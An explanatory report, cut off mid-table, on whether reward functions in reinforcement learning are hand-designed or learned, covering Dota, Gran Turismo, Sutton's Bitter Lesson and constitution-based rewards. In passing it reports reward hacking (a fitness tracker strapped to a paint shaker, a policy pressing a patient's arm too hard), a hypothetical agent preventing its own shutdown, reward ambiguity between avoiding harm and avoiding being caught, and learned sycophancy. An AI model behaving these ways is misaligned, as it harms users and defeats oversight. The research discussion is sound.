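# Where to draw the line between hand-designed and learned reward components

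## The forecast that learned rewards will replace hand-designed ones

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A reward function turns what the system does into a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to increase it. For most of the field's history, people wrote reward functions by hand, typically as a short piece of code for one game or one robot. Researchers have also found ways to learn the function from data, and some of them expect learned rewards to replace hand-designed ones as AI advances. It is hard to say how far that has already happened, because for many rewards in use today, a person wrote one part and a training process produced the rest.

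*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) takes the textbook definition of reinforcement learning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: "learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal". The system learns a policy, which maps the state it is in to the action it takes next. The reward function is separate, and in the classic cases a person wrote it by hand. In Cart Pole, for example, a policy slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright on top of it, and the reward is essentially higher the longer the pole stays up. Larger projects usually add together rewards from several sources. Each separable source, such as a test result or a penalty for crashing, is a reward component, and it is hand-designed if a human chose its content and wrote it down.

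### Go, Dota and Gran Turismo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had about the simplest reward possible: zero on every move until the end, then plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Mathewson points out that the word "win" itself needs a definition. Go players do not share one exact definition of a finished and won game, so the programmers chose the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. Most rule sets agree in most cases and differ in a few rare ones. AlphaGo's reward therefore depends on a human choice about how to score the game.

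Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each steering a "hero", fight to destroy the other side's base. OpenAI (2018) announced its Dota system, OpenAI Five, when it had started to beat amateur teams, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. A match can run to tens of thousands of time steps, so a single number at the end gives very little guidance about which actions earned it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they got round this. They rewarded the system for events that human players generally regard as good, each with its own weight. Some of the weights:

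| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks (an enemy building) | 6 | whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 | one hero |

The designers gave kills a negative reward to offset some of the reward that heroes already earn from the gold and experience a kill brings. Heroes also grow much stronger late in a match and collect more reward then, so the team multiplied everything except the final win or loss by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the time in minutes. Destroying a barracks after half an hour then earns 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so the two teams' rewards sum to zero. They also set a "team spirit" τ between 0 and 1, so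 that hero i receives (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄, where ρᵢ is what the hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. They started τ low to give each hero clear feedback on its own fighting, and raised it later because only the team's success matters in the end.

The OpenAI team then switched off the partial rewards in a small-scale run, left only winning and losing, and had the training count rewards up to an hour ahead instead of three minutes. Somewhat to their surprise, the policy still learned to beat a hand-coded scripted opponent consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which the scripted opponent scores 100 and a gap of about 8 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The researchers who watched its games thought it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. It also needed far more play to reach that level. Mathewson quotes the OpenAI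 team as saying that the win-only agent "trained an order of magnitude slower" and somewhat plateaued in the middle. Because the run was small, we don't know how strong a win-only system would have become with OpenAI Five's full computing budget.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that Sony AI trained to race in a PlayStation driving game. The first reward function gave points for progress along the track and subtracted points for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. The agent set superhuman lap times but raced poorly against other cars. It learned to follow a fast enough opponent and collect its progress reward without risking a crash. The team therefore added a passing reward proportional to the ground the agent gained on each nearby car, with an equal penalty when a car gained on it.

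The team had more trouble with racing etiquette. After a collision, human stewards decide who deserves a penalty, using ambiguous rules and paying close attention to context. The more accurately the team tried to model blame in the reward, the more the stewards and test drivers complained that the agent was much too aggressive. For the final races, the team stopped trying to assign blame and penalised the agent for every collision it was in, with an extra penalty for those that looked unacceptable.

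### Sutton's argument

The forecast about rewards starts from an essay that does not mention them. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, that over slightly more than the length of a research project vastly more of it becomes available, and that the methods able to use it win. He rests the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. People working on AI keep writing what they know about a problem into their systems.
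2. Doing so brings quick gains every time, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. In the long run the approach plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

His evidence comes from four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with self-play had the same success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

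This is a decent inductive argument, though Sutton picked the cases, and it provides almost no direct evidence about rewards. In computer chess, the two camps disagreed about how to find good moves, but both agreed that the goal was checkmate and wrote it into their programs by hand.

Extending the bitter lesson to rewards requires the further assumption that a hand-written reward function is also human knowledge built into the agent. On that assumption, it too would help for a while, then level off and lose to a reward produced by search or learning. Mathewson makes this extension explicitly: "We must apply the bitter lesson to reward design."

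This step doesn't follow as it stands, because Sutton's lesson is about knowledge of how to do a task, and a reward function specifies which task to do. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. If the signs of the reward were swapped so that AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, got plus one for losing, the same learner would become superhuman at losing. More computation would make it better at either game but wouldn't determine which one its designers wanted. A learned reward function has to be learned from something, such as people's preferences or a score, and that source then specifies the task, as the plus sign did for AlphaZero.

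Still, the Dota weights show that a hand-written reward can contain more than a goal. Only the win term defines what OpenAI wanted. The terms for gold, barracks and lanes are advice on how to win, which is what Sutton was writing about. His second observation fits well, since the advice made training much faster. His third has less support here, because OpenAI Five beat the world champions with its hand-set weights in place, and the agent without them reportedly levelled off partway. If enough computation does make the advice useless, the remaining reward will be plus one for winning and minus one for losing, which is shorter but still hand-designed. Sutton would then be right even though no reward had been learned.

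The extension is more convincing for the Gran Turismo stewards, because the programmers could not write down the goal itself, which was fair racing. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture such complexity. A steward's sense of who caused a crash is a good candidate for this approach, and it would be natural to try fitting a model to a large set of stewards' rulings. Extending Sutton's argument from knowledge to rewards therefore looks plausible for goals that exist mainly in people's judgement, but weak for goals that fit in a line of code.

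Sutton might not object to the hand-written line. In lecture slides, he lists four steps by which AI has become more grounded, learnable and scalable. The second is reward, which he describes as "goals in terms of experience". On this view, a reward is already the scalable way to give an agent a goal, whoever wrote the reward.

### Who holds the forecast, and who doubts it

Clune (2019) makes the broadest version of this forecast in *AI-GAs*, writing that "hand-designed solutions eventually are replaced by more effective, learned solutions". He observes that researchers first try to program a whole system. When that proves too hard, they write some of the parts and let machine learning work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they learn the whole system. His clearest example is vision. He also saw the pattern extending to the design of machine learning systems,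 where automatic search had found network designs that set records on standard image benchmarks.

Clune's statement is about solutions in general. His list of parts that a system might one day learn includes shaping and learned losses (a loss is the error measure that training reduces), but not the reward function. He thought the learn-everything route was more likely than manual engineering to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

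Mathewson applies the claim to rewards, writing, "We have to stop designing and implementing reward functions by hand." He shares some of Sutton's reasoning and adds his own. People could write rewards for Go or Dota because people had programmed the games, but nobody programs the world. If a person has to write a reward function for every new task, watch the agent's behavior and then rewrite the function, as Sony's team did for overtaking, agents will not get far outside simulations. He would rather ask people what they prefer, collect the answers in very large datasets and fit a reward model to them.

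This argument from labour doesn't depend on a plateau. It would hold even if hand-written rewards were always better, provided they took too long to write, so it is stronger than the analogy with chess. But Mathewson accepts that coding a preference might be the better choice where it is easy to do and the code leads to the right behaviour.

David Silver and Sutton give more detail in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in a passage that Byrnes reproduces in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They start with quantities that are already measurable, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and energy use. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken; if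 the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user's reports of satisfaction then fine-tune the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and the measured signals below it, so that a little human data can steer a lot of autonomous learning. They offer it as one possible approach. It is more a proposal than a prediction, but in it Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, sketches a learned reward.

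Byrnes thinks the proposal would end in disaster. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could do well by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and a more capable agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because Byrnes expects such research to yield impressive demonstrations and growing profits for quite a while before it fails, and a dangerous method can spread in the meantime.

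Byrnes sets out his real disagreement with the forecast in *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects a future kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and not from imitating human text. He thinks a good reward function for it will look like "legible Python code, not like an inscrutable trained classifier". He knows that developers of today's language models use trained classifiers as rewards, but he thinks this works because a penalty keeps the model close to what it was before. When training optimizes hard against such a classifier, it finds strange outputs that score well but are no good. He argues that brain-like AGI would need this harder optimization because reinforcement learning has to build all of its behaviour from scratch. He adds that any reward for good-looking behaviour is ambiguous between "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught".

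Nobody has built the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes, and how much his argument should count against the forecast depends on whether anyone does. He also says he doesn't know what the code should contain. Part of his claim is about what would work, so it could be true even if developers use a classifier instead. He and Mathewson could both be right about different systems.

Byrnes has also remarked that a reward function is an input to learning and is not itself learned, though he immediately allowed that it can contain separate learning algorithms. This seems right, because policy training takes the reward function as given, but some other process may well have produced it. Without that qualification, his remark would make the forecast false by definition.

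### Why the forecast needs a line

Mathewson tells his colleagues to stop writing reward functions by hand, then says a few pages later that "rewards will continue to come from humans, as they always have". He distinguishes the source of a reward, which is people, from the way it reaches the agent, which may be through code, demonstrations, rankings or instructions. The two statements are consistent only if human judgement used as data does not count as hand design. Someone who ranks a hundred pairs of outputs has shaped the reward without writing any of it down, and Mathewson has to count this as learned. A reader who counts it as hand design will look at the same systems and conclude that hand design never went away.

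Byrnes's favourite comparison, the human brain, is also hard to classify. He thinks the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of legible code. If he is right, that reward function would look like something a programmer wrote, even though evolution found it by blind search. Whether to call it learned depends on whether the word refers to what a reward looks like or how it came about.

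AlphaGo's reward of plus or minus one for a win or loss is clearly hand-designed, and so are DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards. Three other arrangements are harder to classify. In the first, a person writes a constitution, meaning a statement of principles, and a language model scores another model's outputs against it. In the second, people mark which of two outputs they prefer, and a neural network trained on those comparisons scores outputs that nobody has looked at. In the third, a language model writes the tests that decide whether a piece of code passes, so the reward comes from explicit rules that no human wrote.

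## Five meanings of "learned" for a reward component

Tests written by a language model seem paradoxical mainly because people tend to treat "learned" and "specified" as opposites. A slogan from Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, encourages this. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying that traditional code "easily automates what you can specify", while neural networks easily automate what you can verify. That may be right about which jobs are easy to automate, but it doesn't imply that whatever is learned is unspecified. In another passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy describes specification as part of learning. People specify an objective, such as a reward function, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, searches for a network that does well on it.

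A component is specified if its content stands explicitly in code or text before anyone applies it. In the broad sense, it is learned if fitting or search against data or a score fixed its content. All four combinations are possible:

| | Specified | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Reward code that an automated search found | A reward model trained on people's comparisons |
| Not learned | Plus one for a win, minus one for a loss | A person pressing a reward button during training |

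Searched code, which is ordinary readable code selected by score, is probably the least familiar of these. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh that compares such search methods, shows one round of a method called Eureka on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions in Python, and Eureka trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best function, told the language model how the function's parts had behaved during training, and had the model revise it.

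In the button case, a trainer watches the robot and presses the button whenever she likes what she sees. Nobody ran an optimisation to produce her taste for this job, so her presses aren't learned in that sense. They aren't hand-designed either, because nobody has written down what she is looking for, and she might struggle to say. The forecast therefore leaves out some rewards.

### Five tests

"Learned" has at least five meanings, and each gives a different test. The names in the table are this report's labels, not standard terms in the field.

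| Test | Question | The component is learned if |
|---|---|---|
| Form | What computes the reward? | fitted parameters compute it, not explicit code or text |
| Author | Did a human write the content? | no human wrote it |
| Fitting | What fixed the content? | optimisation against data or a score fixed it, for the purpose of making this reward |
| Substitution | If you replace one input and hold the rest fixed, do the rewards change? | they change with the fitted inputs, such as labels or weights, and not with what a human wrote |
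| Compute | What do more computation and no further human design do? | they make the component better |

### Form, and Karpathy's three kinds of software

You can apply the form test to a finished component without knowing how it was made. The test also captures a distinction people care about, as when Byrnes prefers legible code to an inscrutable classifier. AlphaGo's scoring rule is clearly explicit. A reward model is clearly fitted, because its content is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

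Karpathy makes nearly the same distinction, but with three categories. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he calls the code that people write Software 1.0. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which people shape indirectly by adjusting the dataset and running an optimiser. Software 3.0 is prompts, the plain English instructions that program a language model. His example is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. You could write one in Python, train a neural network, or prompt a language model.

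A sentiment classifier could serve as a reward component for a chatbot that should sound cheerful. The form test is easy to apply to the Python version and the trained network. The prompted version seems to be both hand-designed and learned, because explicit text states what to look for and fitted weights compute the answer. This matters because a constitution that an AI judge applies is a prompt of this kind.

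Karpathy also gives a real example of one form replacing another. As the neural network in Tesla's Autopilot grew, the engineers deleted C++ code, including much of the code that combined information from different cameras and across time. This was driving software, not a reward, but if the forecast were about form, it would predict the same kind of change in rewards, and one could measure that change by counting the deleted lines of code.

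The form test does worst on text that was itself learned. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reprints Karpathy's suggestion of "system prompt learning", in which a language model works through a problem, writes down what helped, and keeps the note in its own instructions for next time. Karpathy compares this to reinforcement learning with text edits in place of gradient descent, and says that engineers shouldn't be writing this material by hand. He offered it as an idea with most of the details missing. But if someone applied it to a judge's instructions, the result would be plain English in which every sentence came from trial and error, and the form test could not distinguish it from instructions a person wrote.

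Eureka's code raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Most reward functions in this line of work are weighted sums, and later rounds of search mainly tune the coefficients, so the explicit code contains fitted parameters.

### Who wrote it, and what fixed it

Mathewson complains about writing rewards by hand, so it seems fair to ask who wrote them. People wrote the Dota weights, while a language model wrote the eight button-pressing functions. The researchers withheld the environment's original reward so that the model had to start from scratch.

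The author test can misclassify a component when one party chooses its content and another writes it. An engineer could dictate the Dota table row by row to a language model, which would turn it into code that no human wrote. Asking who chose the content would fix this case. The reward button is a harder case. Nobody wrote anything, so the test classifies the component as learned, even though all of the reward comes directly from a person's judgement.

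The fitting test classifies the button correctly, because nobody optimised anything to produce the presses. It is also closest to what machine learning researchers ordinarily mean by "learned". It counts a reward model fitted to comparisons as learned, but not the Tromp-Taylor rule that AlphaGo's programmers picked. Without the clause about purpose, everything would count as learned, including the engineer's opinions, which her schooling and her ancestors' evolution produced. The clause may exclude too much, though, because a general-purpose language model used as a judge got its weights from fitting done mostly for other purposes.

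Human trial and error causes the most trouble for this test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes reward design as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward. People ran this loop by hand long before language models did, and researchers jokingly call it "graduate student descent". Sony's team was running it when they added the reward for overtaking. They were searching for a reward for this agent, and they judged each version by how the agent raced. Taken literally, the fitting test therefore counts the Gran Turismo reward as learned, along with nearly every hand-written reward that has been debugged.

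A reasonable fix is to require that a machine do the searching. Sutton has something like this in mind when he writes that the search should be "by our methods, not by us". But this brings back a version of the author test, since the same loop now counts only if a machine runs it. Some rewards are also only partly learned. AutoRL, a 2019 method, tuned the weights of reward components that people had defined in advance, so only the weights were learned.

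### What controls it, and whether it scales

Some ingredients of a reward component may have no effect on its rewards. The substitution test checks for this by replacing an ingredient and seeing whether the rewards change. If a developer gives an AI judge a completely different constitution and its scores stay the same, the constitution wasn't controlling them. If she reverses every label in a reward model's training data and refits the model, its preferences should reverse too, so the labels control the rewards. AlphaGo's reward has no labels to replace, but swapping its plus and minus signs would reverse the reward for every game.

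How much AlphaGo's short human-written rule seems to matter depends on which part of it one replaces. Replacing the Go rules with another set would change few scores, so the human choice of rules would look almost irrelevant. Swapping the reward's signs makes the human-written rule look like the only thing that matters.

Biologists have the same difficulty with the word "innate". In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson consider the proposal that a trait is innate if no change to the environment can produce an alternative trait. On this definition nothing is innate. Thalidomide in the womb changes how limbs develop, and growing up in Martian gravity would probably change muscles and bones. Ruling out abnormal environments requires a definition of "normal" that doesn't just rely on intuitions about which traits are innate. For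 rewards, an experimenter would similarly have to fix the range of permissible replacements before running the test. Turning the results into shares of influence is even harder.

The compute test comes largely from Sutton, who recommends methods "that continue to scale with increased computation". A reward of plus or minus one for the result of a game fails the test, since a faster computer returns the same number. Automated reward search is supposed to pass because more compute lets researchers try more candidates, train with each one for longer and keep the best.

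"Best" needs a measure. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the reward, which the agent maximises, from the fitness, by which the designer judges how useful that reward was. The designer's problem is then to find

R* ∈ argmax_R E[F(A(R))]

where R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy that training produces under it, F is the fitness of that policy, and E averages over the luck of training. A reward is good if the policy it produces is good. The compute test asks whether this average keeps rising as the search gets more computation and people contribute no new ideas.

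The evidence so far is mixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published search methods on simulated robots and found diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because those rounds mostly adjusted coefficients. The paper nevertheless draws "two small bitter lessons": search with language models can produce better rewards than people write, and searching over the design of the search procedure helps too. The researchers tried 24 configurations, changing one choice at a time, and the two resulting methods ranked first and second overall. But they call this search "semi-manual", and people selected the options and decided when to stop. The compute test excludes such further human design, so this result supports Sutton less than the phrase "bitter lessons" suggests.

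A rising F can also be misleading. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters, two of the authors, judged all nine unnatural.

A component can pass the compute test without any learning. An engineer could write a reward for a chess-playing agent that scores each move by searching many moves ahead and counting pieces with a fixed formula. With more computation, it would search deeper and generally give better scores, even though the engineer wrote every line and fitted nothing. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about what benefits from computation, a slightly different category from what is learned.

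### Two identical reward programs

Suppose an engineer writes a twelve-line reward function for the button-pressing robot. It gives weighted rewards for moving the gripper towards the button, staying centred and pressing. At another laboratory, an automated search tries a few dozen candidates and returns exactly the same twelve lines. The two programs give the same reward in every situation, so if both laboratories train a robot with the same settings and random seed, they get the same policy.

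Both programs are explicit under the form test. They differ under the author test, because only the engineer's was written by a human. They also differ under the fitting test, unless the engineer arrived at her version after watching robots fail over forty rounds of trials. In that case, authorship may be the only remaining difference.

The result of the substitution test depends on how far back one applies it. Changing a weight has the same effect in either finished program, but if the second laboratory replaces the score that guided its search and runs the search again, it may well get a different program. The same is true of the compute test, since twelve lines of Python don't improve on a faster computer, but the search that produced them might improve with more compute. So the two programs differ only in their history, and the substitution and compute tests detect that difference only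 when applied to the process that produced the code.

For many purposes this history is irrelevant. It doesn't help predict what the robot will learn, because a loophole in the reward has the same effect whoever put it there. Both programs would also satisfy Byrnes's wish for legible code equally well.

A program's history becomes useful when a reviewer can't check everything. If she knows that a search selected the program by its benchmark score, she should look first at what that score leaves out. In one task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A policy from one of these searches scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. If an engineer wrote the program, the mistakes would more likely be in situations the engineer hadn't thought of. The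 two twelve-line programs contain the same mistakes, so their history only gives the reviewer a better guess about where to start.

How the weight was chosen also matters to whoever is accountable for the reward. If the robot breaks something, an investigator may ask why the weight on pressing is 2 and not 20. The engineer might have a reason, but the second laboratory might only be able to say that 2 scored better than the other values it tried. The investigator would then want to know who chose the scoring method.

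The difference that matters for the forecast appears with the next task. If both laboratories now need a robot that opens drawers, the second can change the task description and run its search again, while the engineer has to start over. Mathewson's argument about labour concerns this difference, and Sutton's argument is also about methods rather than individual programs. Inspecting the twelve lines could not show whether either of them is right. Testing the forecast requires finding out how developers made their rewards, which is often much harder than reading the rewards.

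### The dispute over "innate"

The much older debate over which traits are innate and which are acquired has a similar structure. Mameli and Bateson examined 26 candidate definitions of "innate", including present at birth, genetically determined, highly heritable, typical of the species and not learned. They found problems with all 26 but shortlisted eight.

The definitions conflict in some cases. Ospreys learn to snatch fish from the water through long practice. Mameli and Bateson imagine that a mutation once made some ospreys inclined to learn this, and that natural selection then spread it. Catching fish would then be both an evolutionary adaptation and a learned skill. Heritability, the share of a population's variation that comes from genetic differences, gives stranger results. If everyone is born with two legs and a few people lose one in accidents, none of the variation is genetic,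 so having two legs isn't heritable.

Defining "innate" as "not learned" is the counterpart of the fitting test, and it also depends on what counts as learning. If any change caused by perception counts, many features of the brain are learned that would not be if learning meant testing hypotheses. Whether graduate student descent is learning likewise depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted by Ron Mallon, thought that each side in the innateness debate could define its own term only as the negation of the other's. People often use "hand-designed" and "learned" in the same way, which leaves no category for the reward button.

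The comparison is most useful as a warning against inferring one property from another. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* criticises the common inference that if a trait is an adaptation, it is innate, and that its development therefore doesn't depend on learning. The osprey shows why this is unreliable. The same mistake with rewards would be to infer that a component no human wrote is learned, and that it will therefore improve with more computation. The first step fails for a language model's first draft of a reward function, which no human wrote but nobody has yet tested against anything. The second fails for a search that levels off after a few rounds. Mameli and Bateson argue that researchers should have investigated how often the various properties occur together, and that using one word for all of them let people skip that work, which seems true of rewards as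 well.

In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Mameli and Bateson were looking for a scientific replacement for an everyday concept, and most of their counterexamples clash with everyday intuitions about what is innate. Hardly anyone has everyday intuitions about reward components, so engineers are free to stipulate a definition. Mameli and Bateson also concluded that theory gives no grounds for choosing among the useful candidates, but the purpose of classifying a reward component often does guide the choice. The form test suits someone worried about unreadable rewards, and the compute test suits someone extending Sutton's argument. Developers can also run experiments that biologists can't, such as swapping the labels or repeating a search with ten times the budget.

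The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews proposals to drop that distinction from science. One could likewise report five answers for each reward component without ever calling it learned. This would probably describe a single system better. It wouldn't settle whether Mathewson and Clune's predictions are correct, though, because they made them in ordinary words, and the predictions may come true under some of the five tests and fail under others.

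## A human-written constitution applied by an AI judge

The five tests start to give different answers once a person writes a principle and a language model applies it. The best-known method of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which also puts a second trained network between the principles and the reward.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. The usual method needed tens of thousands of human comparisons, too many for anyone to read and summarize. Crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive answers, so earlier assistants learned to avoid difficult questions. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a short list of principles, which they chose in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

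The first stage involves no reward. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which complies with almost any request. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its response and rewrite it to remove the harm. They repeat this several times, drawing a principle from the constitution at random for each round, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.

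The reward comes in at the second stage:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses, A and B, to a harmful prompt.
2. The researchers draw one principle at random and give it to a judge model, together with the prompt and both responses, as a multiple-choice question. *Constitutional AI* used sixteen principles for this step.
3. They read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two options and rescale them to sum to one, so the label for A is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). If the judge gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the label is 0.75.
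4. They mix these labels with the human comparisons for helpfulness and fit a preference model, their name for a reward model, to the mixture.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise the preference model's score.

The last two steps do not use the constitution, so deleting it after step 3 would not affect training. Bai and colleagues describe the preference model as a distillation of "LM interpretations of a set of principles", which seems accurate for its harmlessness half.

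Because the AI judge applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison, the constitution doesn't need to specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. The preference model averages over the resulting labels. If a developer adds a second principle about racism, racism gets a larger share of the labels, even though nobody wrote anything about its priority. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that this sampling leaves open how to rank principles and resolve conflicts. They quote Anthropic's public explanation of Claude's earlier constitution, which described the same random draw.

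Developers have since published longer and more detailed texts. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, has a version dated August 2026. How such a text affects the reward depends on the training method. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, discuss three published methods that put written rules into the training signal: Rule-Based Rewards, safe-completion training and deliberative alignment. In each, a prompted language model decides whether a response satisfies a rule. To classify a particular product's reward, one would also need to know which model acted as judge, whether the reward came from the judge directly or through a fitted network, and how the developer combined the scores.

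### When the judge's score is the reward

In Constitutional AI, the judge finishes its work before reinforcement learning starts, but in other designs it scores every output during training, and that score is the reward. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders et al., 2026) describes a reward of this kind for technical problems. The judge checks a model's reasoning against a list of possible errors and counts it as correct only if none of them applies.

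If the judge scores outputs directly, a developer's edit to the constitution can affect the next reward. In Constitutional AI, the developer first has to generate new labels and refit the preference model. This is still much quicker than collecting new human labels, and Bai and colleagues gave that speed as one reason for the method.

The fitting test also classifies the two designs differently, even if they use the same principles and judge. It counts the preference model as learned, but its clause about purpose excludes a general-purpose judge's direct score. It seems odd that adding a network that merely imitates the judge should make the component learned, and this is a reason to doubt the clause.

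Rule-Based Rewards, which Tong Mu and colleagues published in 2024, splits the judge's work into smaller pieces. A language model estimates how likely a response is to meet each of several criteria, and a formula weights and combines the estimates. Lyu and Rahmani describe the weights as fitted, while another paper lists the method among approaches with hand-set weights. Lyu and Rahmani's description is probably more reliable because it is about this method specifically. If they are right, the weights are learned under the fitting test, even though people wrote all the criteria.

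### From Claude's constitution to 89 weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), the paper with the list, is also the most thorough attempt so far to break such a reward into parts. It converts Claude's January 2026 constitution into a reward whose parts people can read and adjust.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric from the constitution. Each item defines one behaviour, quotes the passage it came from and sets out a scoring scale. One item covers clever arguments for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers in what it says, and 2 if it crosses the line or comes close. Another language model then scored a fixed set of responses repeatedly, and editing agents reworded the items that it scored inconsistently. The finished rubric had 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

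Most of the items rarely came up in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 whose scores varied enough between responses to be informative or that they planned to adjust. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a pool of candidate responses on the 89 items. It then read the whole constitution and picked the best candidate, then the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all.

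The reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

Here φᵢ is the score on item i and βᵢ is its weight. The fitting procedure assumes that, at each step of the ranking, the model picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^r. The procedure finds the weights that make the observed rankings most likely. The weights therefore estimate which behaviours each model favoured when it applied the constitution.

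The researchers then changed some weights by hand and trained a model with the resulting reward. For each prompt, they selected the candidate with the highest reward from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model to imitate it, rather than using reinforcement learning. Because the pool was fixed, the model had no opportunity to search for strange new outputs that would score well. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation, where Byrnes expects learned rewards to fail.

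Within that limit, the steering worked well. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models' answers to the right, and the reverse moved them to the left. The shift carried over to seven topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. The researchers could steer Gemma and Qwen to or past both ends of the range they measured in a set of existing models. On prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, adding weight to helpfulness made all three models more helpful and also more harmful.

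The two adjustments were mostly independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but putting more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed roughly stable, though some models scored lower after training.

#### Flattery and gender bias

Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yet when Gemma ranked responses under that constitution, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured sycophantic responses. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

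Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the problem and correct it. They asked each model to rate the same poem, argument or mathematical solution twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the gap for arguments, which the training data did not include, though some of the gap remained.

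In the last experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the labels. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation that is at least 90% female and the other in one that is at most 10% female. The researchers flipped each comparison that went against gender stereotypes with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1. They then fitted both ordinary neural reward models and the rubric-based reward to these labels. As q rose, policies trained with the neural reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric changed little.

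The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but no item records which gender benefits. A weighted sum of the 89 scores therefore cannot directly represent "recommend nursing to women", however strongly the labels favour it. It could still pick up some of the bias through other items that correlate with it.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the neural reward models trained on 400 hiring comparisons, while the rubric fit used 200 plus unbiased rankings from the other tasks. This may account for some of the difference. Still, the experiment shows how a choice of items can limit what a reward learns from data, and it suggests that "hand-designed or learned" is a poor question to ask about the reward as a whole.

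### Classifying each layer

Three of the five tests apply easily to the separate layers of this reward:

| Layer | Form | Author | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | not learned | not learned | not learned |
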